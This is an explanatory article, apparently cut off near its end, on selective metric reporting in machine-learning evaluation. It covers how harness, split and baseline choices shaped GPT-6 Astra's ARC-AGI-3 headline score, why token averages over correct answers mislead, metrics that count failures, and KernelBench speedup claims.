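# Selective metric reporting in machine learning efficiency and safety results

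## What selective reporting is and why it happens

Selective reporting means choosing which results to present, or how to compute them, in a way that favours a conclusion, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. In machine learning, the results are mostly scores on benchmarks, which are sets of test items with a rule for scoring a system's answers. A single benchmark run can produce thousands of logged outputs, but a paper's abstract or the first paragraph of a product announcement has room for one or two numbers. The writer has to leave out nearly everything, and readers usually cannot see what is missing or why.

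### From raw outputs to a headline number

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The opening paragraph of the announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. At each turn the model receives a coloured grid and replies with one action, so the raw output is a long log of moves. OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation, which built the benchmark and ran the tests, each made some of the choices needed to turn that log into a score of 99.9%.

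Benchmark builders usually divide their test items into subsets for different purposes, called splits. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes three: 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition. The foundation deliberately made the public games easier and keeps public scores off its official leaderboard. Scores can differ considerably between splits. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the older model GPT-5.6 Sol has an official score of 7.8% but scored 13.3% on the public games with the same software. Astra's 99.9% comes from the semi-private games.

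The number of runs is another choice. Language models pick their words partly at random, so two runs rarely agree exactly. The table in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has twelve scores for Astra on the semi-private games, from six levels of reasoning effort under two sets of test software. They range from 17.5% to 99.9%, with no margins of error. OpenAI says in its announcement that its scores are the maximum at any effort. Here the maximum, 99.9%, came at the third-highest setting. The highest setting gave 98.6%, which is also the figure in the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.

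Most of the range in the table comes from the harness, the software and settings that run a model on a test and score its outputs. Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The 99.9% came from the "Provider Adapter" harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The two harnesses measure different things, and there is a reasonable case for each. OpenAI defends the second because ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex use the same settings, while ARC Prize defends the first because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface.

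The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a success. In ARC-AGI-3 the game program does this, which leaves little room for discretion. Other benchmarks use a second language model to grade free-form answers. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, warns that the choice of grader can change the score substantially.

Next come the denominator, meaning the set of cases over which a rate or an average runs, and the kind of average. For each level that a model completes, ARC-AGI-3 awards (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took, with a cap slightly above the human standard. Levels that the model fails score zero. Within a five-level game, level five counts five times as much as level one, and the final score is the mean over all games. Suppose a model finishes the first three of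 five levels and takes twice as many actions as the human baseline each time. The same log then supports all of these numbers:

| What the number measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Official score (squared efficiency, later levels weighted more) | 10% |
| Weighted efficiency without the squaring | 20% |
| Unweighted efficiency without the squaring | 30% |
| Efficiency on completed levels only | 50% |
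| Share of levels completed | 60% |

All five numbers are correct, but they have different estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity a reported number is meant to estimate. The 50% is a conditional metric, which is computed only over cases that meet a condition, here the levels the model completed.

Readers also need a baseline to interpret a score, meaning the existing method or model against which researchers compare a new one. OpenAI's results table puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The technology news site TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold gain. OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote, but TNW concedes that its own launch coverage repeated both numbers without the caveat.

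The human baseline also counts actions only from players who completed the level. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. It also gives a second human figure of 0.067 cents per game, which covers only the brain's energy, priced as electricity. The two human figures differ by a factor of about 19,000. A language model's cost depends heavily on tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. ARC Prize reports that the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens, but this is another conditional metric, because it covers only the 167 pairings of game and effort level that both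 harnesses solved. That is about a third of the pairings if ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six levels.

The usual source for these details is the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capability and safety tests, but some cards leave them out. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card barely describes OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark and omits the number of test items.

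### Fabrication, contamination and bugs

Fabrication means presenting a number that no experiment produced. All twelve Astra scores came from real runs, so none was fabricated. Selective reporting is in one respect harder to catch than fabrication, because anyone who repeats the reported run will probably confirm its score.

Contamination means that test data has leaked into a model's training, so the model does better on the test than it would on unseen material. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects this has happened with its two earlier benchmarks. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC code for matching numbers to colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. Publishing every run would expose selective reporting but would not address contamination, which alters the outputs themselves.

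A bug is an error that nobody chose. When Epoch AI tested one open model through different hosting companies, one host never received the reasoning effort setting, and all three effort levels performed the same. Bugs can push a score up or down, so searching for them only when results are disappointing starts to become selective reporting. OpenAI's researchers examined the ARC-AGI-3 harness because Sol's low score puzzled them, and they found that it discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The discovery seems fair, but a surprisingly high score might not have prompted the same search.

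### Researcher degrees of freedom

The wider argument comes from psychology. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how much flexible choices in collecting, analysing and reporting data, known as "researcher degrees of freedom", can increase false positives. *Questionable research practices* describes simulations that used random data and allowed four kinds of freedom: which outcome to analyse, how many subjects to collect, whether to adjust for other variables, and which experimental conditions to report. When no effect exists, a test should by convention still find one 5% of the time. With all four freedoms combined, the rate reached about 60%, according to *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), a later critique of the paper. Reaching the same rate with independent tests would take about 18 of them, since k tests produce at least one false positive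 with probability 1 − 0.95^k.

Choosing a prompt because it scored well tends to inflate the reported score. Any measured score is the true score plus some luck, and picking the highest score favors good luck. If a researcher fixes the prompt before seeing results, the choice cannot depend on the luck, which averages out to zero over many studies. Epoch AI ran an open model on a 198-question science test with various prompts and settings and got averages between 74% and 80%, differences too small to distinguish from chance. A researcher who had committed to the 80% prompt in advance could report 80% in good faith, but if the researcher had tried them all and kept the best, the same figure would probably be too high.

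Sometimes the configurations really do differ, so luck is only part of the problem. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift estimates towards a number just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data handling, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. From these results, a researcher could report only three models from different companies that all show human-like anchoring, and the selection would look like a careful robustness check.

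Selective reporting does not require a deliberate search. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called the problem a "garden of forking paths". As *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) summarises their point, a finding reflects selection as much as evidence when analysts choose among legitimate options after seeing results. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but different personas. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, in line with their assigned beliefs. The researchers conclude that the central problem is often selective reporting among defensible analyses rather than flawed analysis.

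Astra's score reflects both kinds of choice. OpenAI had published its argument for the harness settings in July, more than a month before the launch, so it did not pick them in response to Astra's published scores. Taking the highest score across effort levels depends on the results, but it made little difference under the Provider Adapter, where the lowest score was 96.7%. The mismatched baseline made a much larger difference than the choice of effort level.

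Choosing after the fact can also be legitimate. An evaluator who wants to find the most a model can do may have to revise the prompts several times. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, allows this if evaluators document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to a plan beforehand, is meant to limit after-the-fact choices.

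### A catalogue of questionable practices

Gavin Leech and colleagues describe 44 practices that can make machine learning evaluations, mostly those of language models, go wrong. Ten of these mainly prevent other people from reproducing a result. Most of the rest fall into three families. Contamination covers any influence of the test set on the model's development. Cherrypicking covers choices among runs and configurations, such as subsetting a benchmark until one's own method wins, trying several harnesses and keeping the most flattering, or tuning a competitor's system less carefully than one's own. Misreporting covers misleading descriptions of what the researchers did or found, including single-run scores without error bars and the omission of negative results. Selective reporting, as defined above, includes cherrypicking and much of misreporting.

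Leech and colleagues also mark whether each practice could plausibly happen by accident, and they think half of the ten cherrypicking practices could. For example, an author may undertune a rival's prompts because they know their own system better.

The catalogue shows that these practices exist and can make a result partly spurious. It includes the caveat that it does not estimate how common they are or how much they inflate scores, and it does not claim that most reported performance is spurious. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, list many machine learning findings that later studies failed to confirm, and they too say that nobody knows how much of the literature has this problem.

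### Incentives, and the case for leaving things out

Leech and colleagues suggest two underlying causes. One is that the people who design a method also have to run the comparison that shows it is better, and journals and conferences seldom want negative results. Herrmann and colleagues also find that most comparisons appear in the paper that introduces the new method, and usually favour it. They cite work on survival prediction in which almost any method could take almost any rank, depending on the datasets, the metric and the way of averaging. They attribute this bias to a general lack of awareness and pressure to publish positive results, and do not think it is deliberate.

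The other cause is that companies now publish research partly as marketing. A high place on a leaderboard can win customers and, as Forlini notes, help a company hire engineers. Leech and colleagues object when a company uses unscientific means and then makes scientific claims, but they see nothing wrong with it trying to build the best product or attract attention.

Companies can also fund the benchmarks they report results on. In late 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which other leading models scored under 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told its maker, Epoch AI, not to disclose this until the day of the announcement. The funding does not show that the score was wrong, but OpenAI had the most to gain from a high one. Outside testing removes only part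 of the problem. ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself and published all twelve scores, but OpenAI still chose which one to put in its opening paragraph.

Omission alone is weak evidence of bias, because no report can show everything. Vaccaro's single question about anchoring had 2,430 versions. ARC Prize's summary of the Astra tests leads with two of the twelve scores. Leech and colleagues consider whether exhaustive reporting would solve most of the problems they list, but they doubt that readers could make sense of it, since supplementary material can already run to hundreds of pages.

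The reply is less convincing when the missing detail would take one clause. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that the computing resources an AI agent receives can change what a coding benchmark measures. Tight limits favor efficient programs, while generous limits favor brute force. Both are legitimate to test, but a score is hard to interpret if the report doesn't state the limits. There is also no settled convention yet about which details a report must include. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 document from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge", so readers have no standard for judging whether an omission is routine or convenient.

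## Efficiency averages taken only over correct answers

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and every extra token adds expense and delay. Researchers who try to shorten the working usually report accuracy and an average token count. Most studies evaluate the two separately, according to the survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Some average the tokens only over correct answers, which avoids rewarding a model for short wrong ones. But this average leaves out the tokens a model spent on wrong answers. It also compares models on different questions, because each model's average covers only the questions it got right.

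### A worked example

Let T be the number of tokens in an output, and let S be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The correct-only mean, E[T | S = 1], is the expected length of an output whose answer is correct. A strong model's average rises when it solves hard problems that need long working, while a weaker model fails those problems, so its average excludes them.

Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones. Models A and B both solve each easy problem in 1,000 tokens. On a hard problem, either model spends 8,000 tokens if it succeeds and 12,000 if it fails. A solves 30 of the hard problems, and B solves 5 of those 30.

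| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 65% |
| Mean tokens, correct answers only | 3,333 | 1,538 |
| Mean tokens, all outputs | 4,200 | 5,200 |
| Mean tokens, problems both models solve | 1,538 | 1,538 |

A's correct answers use 300,000 tokens across 90 problems, and B's use 100,000 across 65. B's mean over correct answers is therefore 54% lower, and a paper introducing B could truthfully report that its correct answers are, on average, less than half as long as A's. But B never solves a problem in fewer tokens than A does. The apparent saving comes entirely from the mix of problems, because 30 of A's 90 correct answers are to hard problems, compared with 5 of B's 65.

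Failures add 120,000 tokens for A and 420,000 for B. Across all outputs, B uses 24% more tokens than A and gets 25 fewer answers right.

For a single model, the size of the omission depends on its accuracy p and on r, the mean length of its wrong answers divided by the mean length of its correct ones:

E[T] / E[T | S = 1] = 1 + (1 − p)(r − 1)

For A, wrong answers are on average 3.6 times as long as correct ones (r = 3.6), and the true average length is 26% above the correct-only average. For B, r is 7.8 and the true average is 3.4 times the correct-only average. If wrong answers are shorter than correct ones on average, r is below 1 and the correct-only average is higher than the true average.

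### How long wrong answers are

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) compared the lengths of wrong and correct answers from 25 models on CogniLoad, a synthetic logic benchmark. Each puzzle describes several people, changes attributes such as their clothes and location through a series of conditional updates, and then asks about one person's final state. Among outputs that didn't hit the token limit, wrong answers were on average 1.23 times as long as correct ones. The ratio was 1.86 for GPT-5 (11,856 tokens against 6,370) and 1.67 for OpenAI's o3. Wrong answers were clearly shorter for only two models, and the lowest ratio was 0.78, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Excluding outputs that hit the limit probably makes wrong answers look shorter than they were, because those outputs are both long and wrong.

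The same data contain a real case of the reversal in the worked example. On correct answers, the small open model Qwen3-8B was slightly more concise than o3, averaging 5,262 tokens to o3's 5,351. Over all outputs, Qwen3-8B averaged 6,405 tokens and o3 averaged 5,869, which made o3 the more concise model. Qwen3-8B was right 41% of the time and o3 was right 89% of the time.

Newer models can show larger gaps. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 24,700 tokens on correct runs and 63,000 on incorrect ones, while GLM 5.1 averaged 18,200 and 62,100. If a model had GLM 5.1's ratio of 3.4 and solved half of its problems, its average over all runs would be 2.2 times its average over correct runs.

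Difficulty partly explains why wrong answers tend to be longer, since hard problems take longer and produce more errors, but it does not seem to be the full explanation. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compares correct and incorrect outputs to the same question, using 100 samples per question for reasoning models and discarding questions where the samples were all right or all wrong. For reasoning models, shorter answers to the same question were more likely to be correct. Models without reasoning training showed almost no difference in length between correct and incorrect answers, with one exception. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) finds across six mathematics benchmarks that longer outputs were more often wrong, even among those that finished well before the 32,000-token limit.

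*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) studied two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models, a distilled DeepSeek model and DeepScaleR. The researchers drew ten samples per question, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. On MATH, which contains competition problems, correct answers averaged 2,907 tokens for the DeepSeek model and 2,460 for DeepScaleR, while wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 for both. The DeepSeek model's gap was much smaller on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems. Its correct answers there averaged 667 tokens and its wrong answers 842.

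A comparison of DeepScaleR with another model on MATH problems gives fairly direct evidence of the selection effect. A problem counts as easy for a model if all ten of the model's samples are correct. DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on problems that were easy for both models and 2,833 on problems that were easy only for DeepScaleR. The extra problems that a model can solve reliably take longer answers, which raises its mean token count over correct answers.

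The pattern can also reverse, with correct answers using more tokens than wrong ones. *KAIO* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ran 17 models three times each on 44 difficult mathematics problems in Korean. GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens when it was right and 5,532 when it was wrong. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 10,931 and 6,570. Most of the other models showed no detectable difference.

With 17 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one false positive. The p-values for these two models, 0.0012 and 0.0001, are low enough to remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. But they may be too low if the tests treated three runs on the same problem as independent.

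The choice of problems may explain the reversal. Son and colleagues kept only problems that earlier models had failed to solve, so their benchmark has few of the easy problems that make correct answers short on other benchmarks. On a uniformly hard test, a short answer may mean that the model stopped without solving the problem. GPT-5's correct-only mean was about 8% below its average over all outputs on CogniLoad and about 13% above it on the Korean problems, so readers cannot apply a standard correction to a correct-only figure.

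Averaging only over correct answers can even hide a real saving. Su and colleagues trained their two models to prefer the shorter of two sampled outputs, whether or not it was correct. Average length fell by roughly 30% to 60%, and accuracy stayed within what they consider an acceptable range. Most of the reduction came from wrong answers, which were longer to begin with. Correct answers shortened by only 10% to 25%, so a correct-only average would have missed much of the saving for anyone paying for the tokens.

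### Papers that report the correct-only figure

In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of mathematics and general questions. In the abstract, they report "28% fewer tokens for correct answers". In the introduction's list of contributions, they compare the mixture with mathematics-only training and describe the result as "reducing token usage by 28%", without mentioning that it covers only correct answers. A reader who quotes the second version will make a claim about all answers.

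The reported saving could be an underestimate. The mixture also raised average accuracy by 1.61% over mathematics-only training, and if the additional correct answers were on harder problems, they would have made the correct-only average longer. But the trained model answers general questions briefly and mathematics questions at length, so an average that pools the two will depend on which kind it gets right more often.

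In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) define efficiency as the average token count of correct reasoning traces. It is one of three measures they propose for the quality of reasoning in the trillion-parameter model they trained. They chose which qualities to measure before running their experiments, so they could not have picked a flattering measure afterwards. They also describe efficiency as independent of whether the final answer is correct, but the score does depend on correctness, since B gets the better score in the worked example only because it fails more often.

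Tang and colleagues conclude that their model has clear advantages in producing structured and concise reasoning traces. In their abstract, they list efficiency as one of the three measures behind this result, but they do not mention that the efficiency measure covers only correct answers.

In *From Long to Short* (2025), Han, Zhan and colleagues introduce EDIT, a method that samples answers under increasingly tight length limits and looks for the shortest one that still seems correct. They define average length over correct solutions, but their description of the metrics later refers to averages over the whole dataset, so it is not entirely clear which version their main results use. They recognise the problem with averaging only over correct solutions, and they give a second set of results with a penalty for failures.

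The penalty changes some comparisons considerably. One baseline is best-of-N, which here samples 64 solutions, finds the most common answer and returns the shortest solution that reaches it. With Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning model on MATH problems, EDIT's solutions were 57.9% shorter than this baseline's, but the penalty reduced that saving to about 7%. On a set of problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, it turned a 34.5% saving into a 14% increase. For Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, however, the penalty raised the saving from 54% to about 60%.

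An unpenalised average can mean very little. In an extreme case from the same results, Llama-3.1-8B answered the AIME problems directly with 5.6% accuracy and a reported average length of 13 tokens. With the penalty, its average length was 11,623 tokens.

### Metrics that count failures

Several existing metrics combine efficiency and success. They all rank A above B in the worked example, but by very different margins, because they penalize failures by different amounts.

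| Metric | Model A | Model B | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | 0.214 | 0.125 | higher |
| Cost-of-pass, if each hard problem is a gamble | $0.054 | $0.374 | lower |
| Penalised length, with a penalty factor of 1.5 | 4,800 | 7,300 | lower |
| PAR2, with a limit of 12,000 tokens | 5,400 | 9,400 | lower |
| Success weighted by path length | 0.90 | 0.65 | higher |

**Correct answers per 1,000 tokens.** Kaiser and colleagues' main statistic, E₀, is total correct answers divided by total tokens, multiplied by 1,000. A has 90 correct answers from 420,000 tokens, and B has 65 from 520,000. *The Price of a Second Thought* (2025) defines "token efficiency" in the same way, as accuracy divided by tokens. Feng and colleagues describe a related measure that also divides by the number of parameters, which raises the scores of small models because they take less compute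 to run.

The result depends on the order of the arithmetic. Dividing S by T for each problem and then averaging gives 0.638 for A and 0.606 for B, so the large difference between them nearly disappears. Kaiser and colleagues reject this version because it gives too much weight to short, lucky successes. It also ignores the length of failures, since zero divided by any number of tokens is zero.

They then break E₀ into three parts. The completion rate, r_ctx, is the share of outputs that finish within the token limit. The conditional correctness, r_logic, is the share of finished outputs that are right. Together with mean length, these give:

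E₀ = 1000 × r_ctx × r_logic / E[T]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an analyst can calculate how much of the gap between two models comes from each factor. If every output in the worked example finishes, r_ctx is 1 for both models and r_logic is 0.90 for A and 0.65 for B. The log gap is 0.54, with 0.33 from correctness and 0.21 from length. If the failures were instead outputs cut off at a 12,000-token limit, r_logic would be 1 for both models and r_ctx would be 0.90 for A and 0.65 for B. E₀ would be the same, but the developer of B would need to fix truncated outputs rather than wrong answers.

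On CogniLoad, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had accuracies of 75% and 76%, but o4-mini was about 2.3 times as efficient. Gemini finished only 77% of its outputs, and 97% of those were correct. Kaiser and colleagues limited the prompt and output together to 32,768 tokens to fit the model with the smallest capacity. They caution that a larger limit could change the result for models like Gemini.

Mean answer length can be broken down further to separate a model's wastefulness from the size of the problems. Let W be the amount of work a problem requires, such as the number of steps in its reference solution. The mean length is the average of W, times the average number of tokens per unit of work, times a factor κ that exceeds 1 if the model uses more tokens per unit on larger problems. In the worked example, suppose an easy problem takes one unit of work and a hard one takes eight. Both models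 then use 1,000 tokens per unit when they succeed and 1,500 when they fail. Over all answers, the average number of tokens per unit is 1,050 for A and 1,175 for B, and the difference comes only from B's additional failures.

E₀ has its own weaknesses. It can favour a model that answers easy questions in few tokens and gets most of the others wrong. On CogniLoad, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an E₀ of 0.114 with 38% accuracy, while GPT-5-mini had 0.089 with 79% accuracy. Token count is also an imperfect measure of the resources a model uses. When Kaiser and colleagues replaced tokens with elapsed time on GSM8K, the two model rankings had a correlation of only 0.27. Their minimum report therefore includes accuracy, mean length, completion rate and conditional correctness alongside E₀, all of which can be calculated from what a standard evaluation already records.

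*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much a user should expect to pay for one correct solution to a given problem. If one attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, a user needs 1/R attempts on average, so the expected cost is C/R. This assumes that attempts are independent and, in practice, that the user can recognise a correct answer.

If a model never solves a problem, R is zero and the cost is infinite. Read literally, the worked example has 10 problems that A cannot solve and 35 that B cannot, so the average cost is infinite for both models. The table instead uses success rates of 75% for A and 12.5% for B on each hard problem. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, one correct answer to a hard problem costs $0.12 from A and $0.92 from B. On average, B is nearly seven times as expensive as A, although it was 1.7 times worse by E₀. The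 gap is larger because cost-of-pass includes the cost of solving every problem, while E₀ pools all the tokens even if some problems stay unsolved.

Infinite averages are hard to use, so Erol and colleagues add a human expert who can solve any problem for a fee. For each problem they take the cheaper of the model and the expert. If an expert charged $5 per problem and the models could never solve the problems they had missed, the average cost would be $0.53 with A and $1.76 with B, nearly all of it for the expert's fee. This calculation assumes that the user knows in advance which problems to send to the expert, so it leaves out the cost of the model's failed attempts.

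On AIME problems, Erol and colleagues estimate that a correct answer costs an average of $2.03 with o3-mini and $14.67 with GPT-4o mini, even though GPT-4o mini is one of the cheapest models per token. For adding two-digit numbers, GPT-4o mini instead costs about a twentieth as much as o3-mini. Success rates near zero take many samples to estimate. A model with a 1% success rate has a 92% chance of failing eight times in a row, and an evaluator who stopped there would record an infinite cost.

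Han and colleagues use a penalised length, which counts a correct answer at its actual length and a wrong one at γ times the length of the longest wrong output, where γ is greater than 1. They use the longest output because a server that processes a batch of requests has to wait for the slowest one. With γ at 1.5, each failure in the worked example counts as 18,000 tokens. Choosing γ means judging how bad a failure is, and a larger value will favour the more accurate model.

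They also plot accuracy against a fixed token budget, which needs no penalty. In the worked example, both models reach 60% with a budget of 1,000 tokens per problem. With 8,000 tokens, A reaches 90% and B reaches 65%, and B does not do better than A at any budget.

Competitions for SAT solvers, which are programs that search for a way to satisfy a logical formula, have dealt with the same problem for years. A solver that gives up on hard formulas would look fast if the organisers averaged only over the ones it solved. Their PAR2 score (penalised average runtime with a factor of two) counts each unsolved formula as twice the time limit. Applied to the worked example, which has a limit of 12,000 tokens, PAR2 would count each failure as 24,000 tokens.

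The organisers set the limit beforehand, so failing quickly does not improve a solver's score. However, the limit does affect the size of the gap. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, A's score would be 9,400 and B's 23,400, even though both models' outputs would be unchanged.

Success weighted by path length rewards navigation agents for both reaching the goal and taking a short route. A failed task scores zero, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route. The final score is the average over all tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 score works in a similar way, and the fast_p metric for AI-written GPU code also counts failed programs in its denominator.

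Language problems have no shortest route, so an evaluator has to choose a reference length. If the references are 1,000 tokens for an easy problem and 8,000 for a hard one, every success in the worked example scores 1 and the metric equals accuracy. If the hard reference is instead 4,000 tokens, because another model solved the hard problems in that many, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.625. The length of a failed answer doesn't affect the score, which makes the metric less useful to someone paying by the token.

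### Comparing models on problems they both solve

Another option is to count only correct answers but compare the models on the same problems. In the worked example, this shows that A and B are equally concise. The ARC Prize Foundation's figure of 49% fewer tokens for GPT-6 Astra comes from this kind of comparison.

Medical statisticians call this problem "truncation by death". Suppose a trial compares patients' quality of life a year after treatment, averaging only over survivors because patients who have died have no quality of life to measure. An effective treatment may keep some very ill patients alive, and their low scores can make the treatment look harmful by bringing down the treated group's average. Similarly, the hard problems Model A solves raise the average length of its correct answers. The same reasoning applies to safety rates that cover only the questions a model answered.

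Statisticians often respond by estimating the effect only for people who would survive under either treatment:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1) = S(0) = 1]

Here Y is quality of life, S is survival, and 1 and 0 in parentheses stand for treatment and no treatment. Each patient receives only one of the two, so researchers can't directly observe who belongs to this group and need further assumptions to estimate the effect. Benchmarks are easier because an evaluator can run both models on every problem and see which ones both solve.

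Comparing answer lengths only on problems that both models solve can give fairly different results from averaging over each model's correct answers. In experiments by Su and colleagues, DeepScaleR's correct answers on MATH were 15% shorter than the DeepSeek model's, but 27% shorter on the problems that both models solved in all ten samples. On GSM8K, DeepScaleR's correct answers were about twice as long as the DeepSeek model's, but 1.7 times as long on the problems that both models solved every time.

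If each model is run only once, the set of problems that every model solves depends partly on luck. When two models each solve a problem half the time, that problem will enter the set in a quarter of such comparisons. Repeated samples reduce this noise, but a strict rule, such as requiring ten correct answers out of ten, also limits the comparison to easy problems.

The set also shrinks as an evaluator adds models. If a third model solved only the easy problems in the worked example, the comparison would cover 60 problems and every model would average 1,000 tokens. In a comparison of five models, the weakest one largely determines which problems count. Readers may get a fair comparison but learn little about how efficiently the models solve the hard problems that people buy reasoning models for.

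If the benchmark has difficulty labels that do not depend on the models, an evaluator can instead hold the mix of easy and hard problems constant. In the worked example, the evaluator averages the length of correct answers separately for easy and hard problems, then weights the two averages by 60% and 40%. Both models get 3,800 tokens. This keeps the hard problems in the comparison, but B's average for them comes from only five answers.

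Neither average counts the tokens used on wrong answers, so both show A and B as equal, although A gets more answers right with fewer tokens in total. A comparison on shared problems can show that a method shortens successful reasoning, but a claim about the cost of running the model also needs the accuracy and the average token count over all outputs.

### When a correct-only average is appropriate

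Averaging only over correct answers is appropriate when the question is about correct answers. For example, someone who reads a model's solutions to learn from them may care how long a good solution is. This is part of the case for EDIT, which Han and colleagues present as a way to produce concise solutions that people can follow. But the length of the final solution is a poor measure of how much compute EDIT uses, because the method can generate up to 64 samples to find it.

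Averaging only over correct answers also makes sense for studying overthinking, where a model keeps writing after it has found the answer, because a wrong output never reaches that point. Feng and colleagues describe a metric for the share of tokens that a model uses before the correct answer first appears. Kaiser and colleagues estimate how much more efficient each model would be if it stopped there. The median model would gain about 30% on CogniLoad and almost nothing on three other benchmarks. Kaiser and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because a real system would not have the correct answer to check against.

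Averaging only over correct answers makes little difference if both models solve nearly every problem. At 98% accuracy, with failures twice as long as successes, the correct-only mean is only about 2% below the mean over all answers. The two sets of solved problems will also be nearly the same, since each model misses at most one problem in fifty. At 65% accuracy, with the same ratio of lengths, the correct-only mean would be 26% too low, and the two models could be solving different problems.

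## Speedup claims for AI-written GPU code

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one step of a computation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Neural networks run as long sequences of kernels. Most researchers never write one, because the PyTorch library supplies a kernel for each common operation. Specialists can often write faster ones in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its processors, for example by fusing several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to travel to memory and back. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, roughly estimates in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Several groups have therefore tried to get language models to write them, and some have announced very large speedups.

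### How KernelBench scores a kernel

Most of these groups use KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025). Each task is a piece of PyTorch code, and the model has to write a faster version with the same output. Level 1 has 100 single operations, level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and level 3 has 50 complete neural network architectures. The harness compares the two versions' outputs on five random inputs and then times both versions repeatedly. The speedup is PyTorch's time divided by the new code's time.

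The benchmark's main metric combines correctness and speed:

fast_p = (1/N) × Σ 1(kernel i is correct and its speedup exceeds p)

N is the number of tasks, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. So fast_1 is the share of tasks on which the model wrote correct code that ran faster than PyTorch, and fast_0 is the share on which it wrote correct code of any speed. An incorrect kernel adds nothing to the sum but still counts in N.

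Suppose model X writes correct kernels for two of ten tasks, each 3 times as fast as PyTorch, while model Y writes correct kernels for eight, each 1.5 times as fast. The average speedup over correct kernels is 3 for X and 1.5 for Y, but fast_1 is 20% for X and 80% for Y. As with token counts, the average over correct outputs leaves out the tasks X failed. Including incorrect kernels in the average would be worse, since a program that returns immediately without computing anything can look almost arbitrarily fast.

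Models from early 2025 did poorly on this measure. DeepSeek R1, the best of the seven that Ouyang and colleagues tested, beat PyTorch on 49 of the 250 tasks.

Reporting fast_p at a single threshold leaves out much of the distribution of speedups. In the example, fast_2 is 20% for X and zero for Y, while fast_1 counts a speedup of 1.01 the same as one of 100. Noise can also push a kernel just over the threshold, so METR counts only speedups above 2% when it reports the share of problems that a model improved. Fast_p is also reliable only if the test harness checks correctness and measures runtime accurately.

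### The AI CUDA Engineer

The Japanese start-up Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 20 February 2025) describes a system in which language models translate PyTorch code into a working CUDA kernel, and an evolutionary search then generates 40 variants per task to find a faster one. Sakana advertised kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch for common operations (Halfacree, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

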